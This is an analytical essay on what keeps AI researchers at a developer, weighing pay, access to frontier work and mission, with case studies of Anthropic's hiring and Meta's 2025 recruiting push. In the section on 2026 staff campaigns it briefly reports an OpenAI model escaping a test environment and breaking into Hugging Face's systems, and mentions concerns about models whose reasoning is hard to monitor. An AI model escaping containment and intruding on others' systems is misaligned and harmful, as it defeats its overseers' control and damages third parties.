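There is some evidence that people who choose industry have different tastes from those who prefer academia. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. Those who preferred a career in industry showed a weaker "taste for science", which includes the desire for independence, publishing and recognition from peers. They also cared more about salary and access to resources, which gives some support to both the equity view and the frontier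 view.

In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) studied more than 1,900 doctoral candidates nearing the job market. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to enter industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give it up. They also wanted higher pay when they were allowed to publish, so an employer could not hire them cheaply just by offering good research conditions.

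In a related study, *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest pay they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in their publishing rules. They point out that some scientists may accept lower pay to publish because publications will help them earn more later. Such scientists may then demand a rise or leave. A researcher might likewise accept less from a frontier developer to gain experience that a rival will pay for, and so seem devoted to the frontier until a good enough offer arrived.

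The best data on AI researchers' pay come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked publications to US employment records for 42,000 people. Researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry published 65% fewer papers a year, and their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. The increase in such moves came mainly from young researchers joining companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees.

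These moves fit the frontier and equity views equally well. Many large technology companies had far more compute than universities, and pay at the top of industry more than tripled between 2001 and 2021 after adjusting for inflation. Nobody can separate the two motives when the same employers offer both compute and high pay. The earnings data also end in 2021, and OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to be among the study's older companies.

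### A survey of AI workers

Semafor and G42's *What AI Experts Want From Their Employers* reports a late-2024 survey of 750 American AI professionals. G42 is an AI company, and the report was part of a paid partnership with Semafor's content studio. Asked what would make them seriously consider a job offer, 38% put salary and bonuses among their top three factors, 33% chose the opportunity to work on cutting-edge AI, and 13% chose a match between their values and the company's purpose. The report's introduction claims that pay matters less than cutting-edge projects, but slightly more respondents chose pay.

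The 208 respondents who focused on research were less swayed by money than those who put AI systems into use. Only 44% would immediately consider an offer with a higher salary, compared with 62% of the other group. Half would consider moving only for a "substantial" offer, compared with a third of the other group. The research group was also more likely to rate autonomy in decisions as very important (51% compared with 39%).

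Few of these people can have been frontier researchers. About half of each group said they would consider changing jobs for a base salary between $100,000 and $200,000, and 70% of the research group were interested in a future in IT infrastructure and support.

### Staying at the frontier with less revenue

If researchers follow the frontier, a developer whose access to compute was secure could lose half its sales without losing researchers, as long as its models kept up with its rivals'. Researchers would start to leave once the models fell behind, even if the share price was still rising.

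Whether the models keep up depends on what the developer gives up. If it stops selling advertisements or turns away customers in some countries, it loses little that its researchers need, apart from what they would have learned about the models' faults from those customers' complaints. If it stops improving its models' ability to write software, it loses both a lucrative product and a tool for building the next model.

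Suppose that progress is proportional to research effort, and that a developer spends a fraction s of its effort on general capability while equally strong rivals spend all of theirs on it. After t years, the developer is (1 − s) × t years behind. If it moves a fifth of its effort elsewhere, it falls about two and a half months further behind each year and is about seven months behind after three years. It would fall behind more slowly if it could copy its rivals' ideas, and faster if better models sped up the rivals' research.

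It is unclear how large a gap researchers would tolerate. Chen dismisses the value of being ahead for a few weeks or months and says finding the next major method matters much more. He also says OpenAI had spent half a year strengthening pre-training, the first large stage of training, and could now compete with Gemini 3 at that stage. Researchers who expect their lab to recover may accept being behind for a while. They would find it harder to accept a permanent decision to put less effort into general capability, because it would remove most of the reason to expect a recovery.

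### Safety research as a narrower frontier

The developer could instead try to lead in a smaller field, such as safety research, which studies how to make AI systems reliable and keep them under human control. It could offer safety researchers more chips than any rival and let them choose their own problems. But much of this work requires a frontier model, since a method that controls a weak model may fail on a stronger one. If the developer's own models fell far behind, its safety researchers would need to use a rival's, and the rival might give them less access than they would have to an in-house model.

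A researcher who mainly wants difficult problems and the respect of other specialists might accept this substitute, but one who wants to be first to transformative AI is unlikely to. The developer would also have less commercial reason for secrecy, so it could offer researchers the freedom to publish, which the biologists in Stern's study accepted lower pay for. The survey of doctoral candidates suggests that this freedom would appeal most to the most able researchers, although they would still be expensive to hire. The developer would still have to keep some results secret, such as new ways to defeat a model's safeguards.

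A developer needs to satisfy enough researchers, not all of them. Roytburg reports an estimate by industry insiders that fewer than 1,000 people in the world can advance the frontier on their own. If a fifth of them would be as happy to lead in safety research as in general capability, a developer that needed 100 such people would have fewer than 200 candidates and would have to persuade more than half of them.

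## The view that researchers follow a developer's mission

According to the mission view, many researchers accept less money to work for aims they share. A developer that gave up revenue for one of those aims, such as making AI safer, would therefore lose fewer researchers than one that lost as much through commercial failure. It might also attract some who had stayed away while it looked like any other company.

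### How a mission can make up for lower pay

Suppose a researcher would accept up to *m* dollars a year less than a rival pays, because of the developer's mission. The researcher stays as long as

developer's pay + *m* ≥ rival's pay

In the earlier example, a one-third fall in the share price left a researcher's pay about $670,000 below a rival's offer. The researcher stays only if *m* is at least that much. If *m* is $500,000 and the shares fell because customers disliked the product, the researcher leaves. But if they fell because the developer held back a dangerous model, the researcher may trust its promises more. That could raise *m* to $800,000, and the researcher would stay.

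A mission also affects who joins. If 200 of 1,000 qualified candidates would give up $1 million a year for the mission and the other 800 would give up nothing, a developer that pays $500,000 a year less than its rivals attracts only the 200. If its shares then rise so much that it pays more than its rivals, all 1,000 want to join, and it has to work out which ones care about the mission. A company that hired most of its staff while its shares were rising quickly could therefore lose many of them after a commercial sacrifice, even if its first employees were devoted to its aims.

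Any developer can claim to care about safety, so researchers have little reason to believe the claim until the developer gives up profit for it. Even then, the sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if the lost profit exceeds what the developer gains from easier recruitment and a better reputation. Suppose a sacrifice loses $1 billion in profit and brings in $300 million from these benefits. A developer interested only in profit would not make it, but one that also valued safety for its own sake at $900 million would, so researchers could infer that it was sincere. If the sacrifice lost only $200 million, both developers would make it and researchers would learn nothing about which one was sincere.

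This limits how much a developer can hope to gain. If a sacrifice attracts enough recruits to make up for the loss, it does not prove sincerity, because a cynical company would make it too. Researchers also need to know what the company actually gave up. A company might withhold a model because it lacks the chips to serve it, then say it did so for safety. Its staff could probably tell the real reason, but recruits might not.

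### Amodei's refusal to match Meta's offers

When Meta made very large offers to Anthropic employees in 2025, Dario Amodei refused to match them. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*, Amodei said on a podcast that matching the offers would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that employees were staying anyway.

Fairness and thrift were both reasons not to match outside offers. Suppose Meta offers $10 million a year to one of 20 equally good researchers who each earn $2.5 million. Matching the offer would cost the company an extra $7.5 million a year and leave the other 19 earning a quarter of what their colleague does. Raising all 20 to $10 million would cost an extra $150 million a year. If the company refuses, it loses at most one researcher, unless Meta goes on to approach the others.

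Those who stayed may have believed in the mission, and equal treatment may have strengthened that belief. But they also held shares in a company then worth about $170 billion. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, it was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026, nearly nine times as much. Unlike the $1.18 trillion given earlier, that figure includes shares that staff and investors are entitled to but do not yet hold. The share price rose somewhat less because Anthropic issued new shares. Even so, someone who kept $2 million a year in Anthropic stock may have done at least as well as someone who took $10 million a year from Meta. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2025, but employees who expected even part of the rise had a financial reason to stay.

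### Hiring for the mission when the shares are valuable

By 2026, Amodei was worried that new staff were coming for the money rather than the mission, one source told Axios. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, reported the same worry and wrote that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result.

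In *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, Fore (2026) reports that one candidate answered that this would not make them happy, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. IT之家's *Anthropic面试流程曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Axios report, adds that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. It also says two former employees said the question was not originally part of the interview, although some applicants remember a similar one from 2025.

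Answers to this question are weak evidence of what people would do. The candidate described the interview on a public website, so later applicants can learn which answer to avoid, and some pay for coaching. Other parts of the process are harder to fake. According to 虎嗅网's *万亿美元AI公司，面试时禁止使用AI* (2026), interviewers repeatedly ask about ethical dilemmas candidates have faced at work, and give credit for well-argued criticism of Anthropic. Candidates who score poorly in this interview are ruled out even if they passed every technical round. IT之家 reports that Anthropic does not negotiate pay, so people who want to bargain for the highest pay may go elsewhere.

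After the listing, Amodei also asked new hires who had turned down rival companies to tell those companies why. Fore (2026) quotes the reasoning in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*: "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it". If recruits say they refused a rival because of its safety record, the rival learns that it is losing researchers because of that record. A sacrifice by one developer could then pressure others to make similar ones, which would narrow the gap in pay.

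### Pledges to give wealth away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, but Canelakes found that the prospectus calls it a voluntary and revocable expression of intent. The co-founders have not decided when they will give, how much each time or to whom. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money until the donor recommends a charity. That is about 2% of the shares listed under Amodei's name.

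Ordinary employees can pledge shares too, and about half of them do. Canelakes reports that the company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. The news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring $53 billion in matching shares. If these estimates are right and the company matches every pledge in full, longer-serving staff made about two thirds of the pledges by value. This fits the idea that the early employees were the most altruistic, but they also have the most shares to give.

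The match works as pay that only donors value. An employee on the higher rate who plans to give away $1 million in shares can direct another $3 million to charity, while one who plans to spend the money on a house gets nothing extra. The match therefore makes Anthropic more attractive to altruistic recruits without raising everyone's pay. Shareholders bear the cost, as Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

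People who intend to give their shares away may still want a high share price. Suppose an employee has pledged 10,000 shares, which the company matches three to one, and the price is $90. Charities would receive 40,000 shares, worth $3.6 million. If the price falls by a third, the charities lose $1.2 million, of which only $300,000 comes from the employee's own shares. Someone who believes that every few thousand dollars can save a life may find that loss harder to accept than a fall in their own savings. The company's charitable fund creates a similar incentive. It holds 5% of the company, and the board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in value above a set level.

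*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If Anthropic announced a costly sacrifice before then, the donors among them could not protect their gifts by selling first.

A donor might still support the sacrifice if it did more good than the lost donations, but two equally generous colleagues could disagree about whether it would. Someone who gives mainly to global health would compare the lives those gifts could save with an uncertain reduction in the risk from AI. Someone who gives to AI safety research might think that holding back a dangerous model achieves the same aim more directly.

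### The staff campaigns of 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week later, employees of the leading developers published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The 1,171 signatories included Amodei, Chen and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

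Signing was not much of a sacrifice for most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the petition, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, took more of a risk, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an argument against this approach the same day. The petition also concerned tools for slowing the whole industry. According to its text, competition discourages any company from slowing down alone, so a researcher could sign it and still oppose a sacrifice by their own employer.

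Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other companies who by autumn were publicly criticising their employers' strategy and trying to change company policies. Their scarcity gave them influence. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. This is one unnamed person's opinion, but that person would lose money if researchers left.

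Some OpenAI researchers criticised a pro-AI political group that had received money from the company's president, Greg Brockman, who then dropped plans to give it another $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal messages. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions mainly to how quickly its technology was advancing. Curi's sources say executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI, so staff pressure was probably only one of the causes.

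Researchers elsewhere also had some influence, and complicated Anthropic's attempts to settle its dispute with the Pentagon. But the concessions that staff won at OpenAI cost the company little, because dropping a donation saves money and neither bill stopped OpenAI from selling its models. These concessions are evidence that researchers care about safety and that managers listen to them, but not that researchers would accept lower pay.

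On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, they denied leaking to the press and wrote that they had followed the company's working norms. They described OpenAI's mission as "central to our lives".

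Their letter contained three requests. First, they asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees. Second, they asked it to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns openly and to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. Third, they asked OpenAI and other developers to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, for example by making their written reasoning harder for people to follow. If such changes produced better models, a developer that refused them would fall behind any rival that adopted them.

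### Resignations over safety

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon had worked on pre-training, so the case shows that people who build the models can care about safety as much as those who study it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon left the industry and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI. According to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw Coxon's posts.

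Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his stock would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). This is stronger evidence of conviction than an interview answer or a signature, because leaving meant giving up the stock. On the equity view, someone in his position would have waited the two months.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe, but was trying its best. Several other colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns without leaving. They may have stayed because they thought they could do more good inside the company, because of their shares, or both.

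Anthropic might have kept Coxon by selling less, since he complained about competitive pressure. But he also argued that private companies should not be making such decisions alone, and selling less would not have answered that objection.

### Pay at companies with social aims

Studies of other industries offer a rough idea of how much pay people will give up for a purpose. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, a working paper first circulated in 2020, Krueger, Metzger and Wu used Swedish administrative records linking employees to employers and found that workers earned about 9% less in companies in more environmentally sustainable sectors. The gap was larger for highly skilled workers and grew over time. The more sustainable companies were also better at recruiting and keeping skilled staff, which is hard to explain if they simply paid badly.

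In the example above, a 9% discount on the $2.5 million package would be $225,000 a year, about a third of the $670,000 that the researcher loses when the shares fall by a third. Since $2 million of the package is stock, the discount would offset a fall in the share price of only about 11%. AI researchers may feel more strongly about their work than the average Swedish employee does about the environment, particularly if they think human survival is at stake. They may also be more willing to give up part of a very large income, since someone who earns $1.83 million can still live comfortably.

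The study compares sectors that differ in many ways, so some of the gap could reflect job security or working hours. It also measures a steady difference in pay between employers. If a developer gave up revenue, its staff would face a sudden loss, which may be harder to accept than a lower salary chosen at the outset.

An experiment gives better evidence about cause and effect, though for a very different kind of job. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a company and recruited real workers, varying the pay and whether the advertisement described the work as socially oriented. The social message increased the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% wage increase would have. It also attracted more productive workers. But applying for a job takes little effort, and these applicants were not choosing between offers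 worth millions.

### How far the mission view extends

Researchers who would give up a lot for safety may be a minority. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. The company had roughly 4,000 staff in 2025, so about a tenth signed, or a smaller share if it had grown by July 2026. Researchers may have signed at a much higher rate than office staff, and some people who agreed with the petition may have preferred not to sign. But most signatories had given up nothing, so the number who would accept a large pay cut is probably smaller.

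Growth tends to reduce the share of employees committed to a company's mission. If a company starts with 200 people, 80% of them committed, and hires 4,800 more, of whom 40% are committed, the overall share falls to about 42%. The kinds of jobs also change. In August 2026, Fore reported that Anthropic was advertising more than 500 positions, about 90 of them in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Sales staff may care about safety too, but a decision to turn away customers directly threatens their work. Anthropic can slow the decline in commitment through its interviews, and it needs commitment most among its researchers, so it might survive a sacrifice that many of its other employees disliked.

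Mission-minded researchers may also disagree about what the mission requires. Many think safety depends on careful developers staying at the frontier, because otherwise a less careful one would lead. They might see giving up revenue as a mistake, especially if it slowed the company's research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators in its offices but will slow its research only if the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Staff who joined because they accept this strategy might object if the company slowed down alone. Guaranteed compute would weaken their objection, since the developer could sell less without doing less research.

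Anthropic's success is a poor test of the mission view because its staff have not had to choose between mission and wealth. They joined a company that promised to develop AI responsibly, and its shares then made many of them rich. They could sincerely support the mission, pledge half their shares to charity and still leave if the other half became worthless. Even Coxon's case is inconclusive, since he may already have owned valuable shares from earlier grants. Better evidence would come from researchers who stayed at a developer after it made a large sacrifice for its mission and its shares fell, while rivals offered them more.

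## Can money alone move researchers? Meta's 2025 hiring push

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some researchers at the leading labs many times the usual pay. Its own models had fallen behind, so most of those who accepted left labs with more advanced models. Meta's recruiting is the closest thing to an experiment on whether money can outweigh researchers' other reasons for staying at a lab, though a rough one, because Meta chose whom to approach and negotiated each offer privately.

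### Meta's position in spring 2025

Meta had been a leader in open models, which anyone can download and run. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) says two models in Meta's Llama 3 series were the best open models when they came out. Llama 4, released in spring 2025, was a failure. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the model worked at least as well as the industry leaders' models, but Quartz reports that researchers largely decided it had been designed to look more advanced than it was. Meta's assistant reached a billion people a month, but the assistant's separate app had only 450,000 daily users.

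In June Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, for $14.3 billion. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new AI team. Kan and colleagues describe the deal as a way to hire Wang and the best of Scale's safety and evaluation staff. But Meta also got nearly half of the company, so the price is a poor measure of how much it valued Wang. Meta also spent more than $1 billion to buy out the venture fund of two other recruits, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

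### The new lab

Meta renamed its whole AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division has thousands of staff, but most of the attention went to TBD Lab, a small group within it where Meta put its most sought-after researchers. According to The Decoder, the group worked almost entirely apart from the rest of Meta, had full access to the company's infrastructure and reported directly to Zuckerberg. Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime head of AI research, now reported to Wang.

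Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. He invited candidates to his homes and ran a group chat with other executives called "Recruiting Party". According to Roytburg, Mark Chen of OpenAI said that Zuckerberg had cooked soup for researchers and delivered it to them.

Besides money, Meta was therefore offering recruits a great deal of compute, a small team of well-known colleagues and regular contact with the person who controlled the company. On the frontier view, researchers want these things, but they also want good models, which Meta did not yet have. To isolate the effect of pay, Meta would have had to offer similar people the same job at different salaries. Nothing suggests that it did, so nobody can say how many recruits would have come without the compute, or with the compute but at ordinary pay.

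### The disputed figures

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff in a leaked meeting that Altman's account was "dishonest" and exaggerated. Bosworth said that some offers were very high, but that they went to a small number of leaders and were not simple cash bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who had just left OpenAI for Meta, also denied getting a $100 million signing bonus.

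Wired then reported, citing several people with direct knowledge of the deals, that packages were worth up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. Meta had made at least ten such offers to OpenAI employees, mainly for leadership roles.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Altman may have been using "bonus" loosely, and his $100 million could be the first year of a package like the ones Wired described. Bosworth disputed the form of the payment and how many people were getting it, but did not deny that some offers were very large. Beyer could speak only for his own contract. Altman had a reason to exaggerate, because larger offers would make the OpenAI staff who refused them look more loyal. The Decoder also suggests that he may have wanted to disrupt Meta's recruiting by making later candidates ask for more. Meta had a reason to understate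 its offers, because it had to negotiate with those candidates. Wired's account is the most credible, though its sources were anonymous and its figure is a maximum that most recruits probably came nowhere near.

The form of payment matters because a researcher who leaves early forfeits unvested stock but may keep a cash bonus. The table compares three packages, assuming the bonus never has to be repaid and share prices don't change. The split in the last row is invented, but it fits Wired's totals and its report that the packages included stock that vested immediately.

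| Package | Kept after one month | Kept after one year | Kept after four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million cash signing bonus | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 million in stock, vesting evenly over four years | $2.1 million | $25 million | $100 million |
| $300 million over four years: $50 million at once, $50 million over the first year, $200 million over the next three | $54 million | $100 million | $300 million |

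Of two offers both reported as "$100 million", one can thus be worth almost 50 times as much as the other to someone who leaves after a month. Immediate vesting also weakens Bosworth's distinction, because stock that a recruit owns on the first day works much like a cash bonus. Such stock may even give recruits less reason to stay than cash would, since employers can often reclaim a cash bonus from someone who leaves early.

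The largest reported offer was to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. It could have been worth up to $1.5 billion, but only if he earned the top bonuses and Meta's shares did very well, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Tulloch turned it down but joined Meta some months later on terms that neither side has disclosed, so the $1.5 billion may have little to do with what he was paid.

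### Who accepted and who refused

By the end of June 2025 Meta had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers, most from OpenAI and a handful from Anthropic and Google. The Decoder names seven from OpenAI. Three of them, Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, had opened OpenAI's Zurich office only in late 2024, after leaving Google DeepMind. The other four, Jiahui Yu, Hongyu Ren, Shuchao Bi and Shengjia Zhao, had worked on some of OpenAI's main models, including GPT-4.1, o1 and o3. An OpenAI engineer called their loss "huge" and was disappointed that the company's leaders had not kept them.

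Meta kept hiring after that. Kan and colleagues list Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung and Zhiqing Sun from OpenAI, and Tulloch and three early staff members from Thinking Machines. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz, another Thinking Machines co-founder, joined Meta in August 2026 after returning to OpenAI for part of the year. Meta could still attract well-known people more than a year after its first offers, when it had a rebuilt lab to show candidates.

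Refusals are harder to count, because people who stay rarely announce it. Half of Chen's direct reports refused, but he did not say how many people that was. Amodei said that Anthropic's employees were staying. Tulloch refused once and accepted later. These accounts don't give an acceptance rate, and neither does dividing the seven named hires by Wired's ten offers, because ten was a minimum that covered only the largest packages, and some of the seven may have joined for less.

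OpenAI lost seven people to Meta, about 1.4% of a research staff that numbered about 500 later that year. But Meta was choosing people it thought could rebuild a lab, so the percentage understates the loss.

One OpenAI employee told Wired that it would take about as much money as Meta was offering to get them to go there. Others at OpenAI doubted that they would have as much influence at Meta. The first response fits the equity view and the second fits the frontier view, though both came from people at the same company who had heard about the same offers.

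Because OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares might rise sharply, refusing Meta's offer doesn't show that a researcher put other things ahead of money. Recruits could sell Meta's stock as soon as it vested, but Meta was already one of the world's most valuable companies and its share price depended mostly on advertising, so even a very successful lab might not multiply it. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing fast, so their staff could turn down a much larger package from Meta for purely financial reasons, like the researcher in the earlier example who expected OpenAI's shares to triple.

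### Counter-offers at OpenAI

OpenAI competed with Meta on pay to keep its staff. After four senior researchers left within a week, Chen told employees in an internal message that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Quartz reports that he and Altman were working "around the clock" to talk to staff with offers from Meta. Chen wrote that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp", or adjusting pay, and looking for creative ways to reward its best people. The company prepared individual retention plans and made last-minute counter-offers. Bosworth also said that Altman was countering Meta's offers.

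Some of Meta's offers were "exploding" offers, which expire if not accepted quickly. A short deadline leaves the candidate's employer little time to learn of the offer and respond. OpenAI was about to give its staff a week off, and another of its leaders warned that Meta would use the break to press them for quick decisions while they were away from their colleagues. The leader told staff that they did not have to accept on the spot and asked them to get in touch if Meta contacted them.

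A counter-offer can keep a researcher without matching the outside offer. Suppose a researcher earns $2.5 million a year at OpenAI, has a $10 million offer from Meta, and would need at least $6 million more to leave a project and colleagues they like. Meta's offer is $7.5 million higher, so without a counter-offer the researcher leaves. If OpenAI raises their pay by $2 million, the gap falls to $5.5 million and they stay. This fits Chen's later statement that OpenAI did not match Meta dollar for dollar. That statement is not evidence that money was unimportant, because people who stayed for less than Meta would have paid may still have needed a pay rise.

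The refusals by Chen's direct reports came before Meta had hired anyone from OpenAI, so these pay changes probably influenced them less. Later refusals are weaker evidence of conviction. It is also hard to tell how much Meta's campaign cost OpenAI, because OpenAI's stock compensation was already rising steeply and it may have removed the vesting cliff for other reasons.

OpenAI's head of human resources called Meta's tactics "desperate" and "unethical", according to The Decoder. OpenAI also copied at least one of them when Chen began delivering soup to people he hoped to hire from Meta.

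### Who left Meta

Reports of departures began within weeks, including one from The Decoder that some superintelligence hires had already left for OpenAI. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge, in an article that techyes reposted, that only one active member of TBD Lab had left, Ethan Knight, who had stayed for less than a month. Two others whom reports had counted, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, never started in the lab. The group reportedly had about 50 top researchers, so one departure was about 2% of it. Meta had an interest in a low count, but the people it named could have contradicted it.

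Some longstanding employees left in the same weeks. Bert Maher, who had spent 12 years at Meta and helped build widely used AI programming tools, went to Anthropic. The National CIO Review's *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit* reports that Tony Liu, who managed teams working on the chips for training, left after more than eight years. Large offers to newcomers may unsettle existing staff who earn far less, though these two may have left for other reasons.

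By summer 2026, several of the prized recruits had left Meta, some of them for OpenAI, according to Axios. In April, Meta had also hired three people from the team that secures OpenAI's compute. By July, one of them had quit over the culture of Meta's infrastructure division.

Tulloch's exit attracted the most attention. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 9 September that he had delayed leaving until Meta launched its new assistant, Muse, which it had announced the day before. The reason for his departure was unclear. Two days later, *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (InternetUA, 2026) reported that he was joining Anthropic to make its models faster to train and cheaper to run.

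Tulloch had worked at Meta for 11 years before leaving for OpenAI in 2023, so he knew the company well when he went back. His move to Anthropic fits all three views of what researchers want, because Anthropic had better models and a safety mission and was two months away from a listing at more than $1 trillion. Still, whatever Meta paid him kept him there for only about a year. He waited until the launch to leave, which suggests that he cared about finishing the project, although the timing could also have coincided with a vesting date.

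### What the lab produced

Meta's first model from the new lab, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that it did well on tests of health knowledge and image understanding but was weaker at programming and at carrying out tasks on its own. On most tests it was behind two open Chinese models released at about the same time. Kan and colleagues wrote that Meta's position had arguably worsened since Llama 3, but that the speed of improvement mattered more than the starting point. They tried the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, and thought it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, but they did not plan to move any of their own work to it. Even on optimistic assumptions, they did not expect Meta to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI before the end of 2026.

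The improvement came faster than that. In September Meta said it had caught up with both companies (Wheatley, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The model behind this claim, Muse Spark 1.3, ranked third on the Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests run by Artificial Analysis. Only two Claude models ranked higher (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026), though the version of Muse Spark that ranked third was available only to Meta's partners.

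On 12 October, fourteen months after starting its AI overhaul, Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Alex Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026). In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Lambert also placed the new models behind only Opus 5.5 on traditional tests, but asked whether Meta belonged with OpenAI and Anthropic or in a second group with Google and xAI.

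The ranking changed two weeks later, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its index. It keeps the questions or answers private for 60% of the new version. Opus 5.5 again scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google came next at 50, so no Meta model can have scored above 50. Muse Wonder, the smaller of the pair, scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). But Muse Wonder Full led one of the nine tests, and a cheap model that Meta released in November matched a small Claude model at a third of the cost per task.

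One explanation for the drop is that Meta had tuned its models to well-known public tests, as the newsletter Understanding AI had suspected of Muse Spark. The newsletter's author thought the scores overstated the model's usefulness and doubted that Zuckerberg could buy a first-rate team for post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves. Another explanation is that the new index gives a quarter of its weight to science, where Meta's models may be weaker. Meta's own published results suggested that Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than its predecessor's record would have predicted. Either way, Meta went from a widely criticised model to one close behind the leaders in about a year and a half, but did not clearly reach the frontier.

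The recruits were only part of the reason for this progress. Kan and colleagues report that Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to write training exercises for its models and recorded employees' screens to make the exercises realistic. They also projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, although it would use some of that for advertising and recommending posts. Meta would probably have made slower progress with the same researchers but less data or fewer chips, and it might have improved on Llama 4 even without the recruits.

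### What a rival's offers can do to a developer

A developer that gave up revenue could face the same kind of offers Meta made to staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, but would have less money to respond. A package of $300 million over four years averages $75 million a year, or 50 times OpenAI's average stock compensation per employee. Matching it for ten people would cost $750 million a year, about an eighth of what OpenAI spent on stock for its entire staff in 2025. Matching it for all 500 researchers would cost $37.5 billion a year, nearly three times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A rich rival can therefore offer a few researchers packages that the developer could not afford to give everyone.

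Roytburg puts Meta's recruiting budget at $10 billion, which would pay for 33 people at the highest reported rate. At that rate, Meta could hire away the leaders of several projects at another lab, but not most of its researchers. Whether the lab could cope would depend on how easily others could take over the leaders' work.

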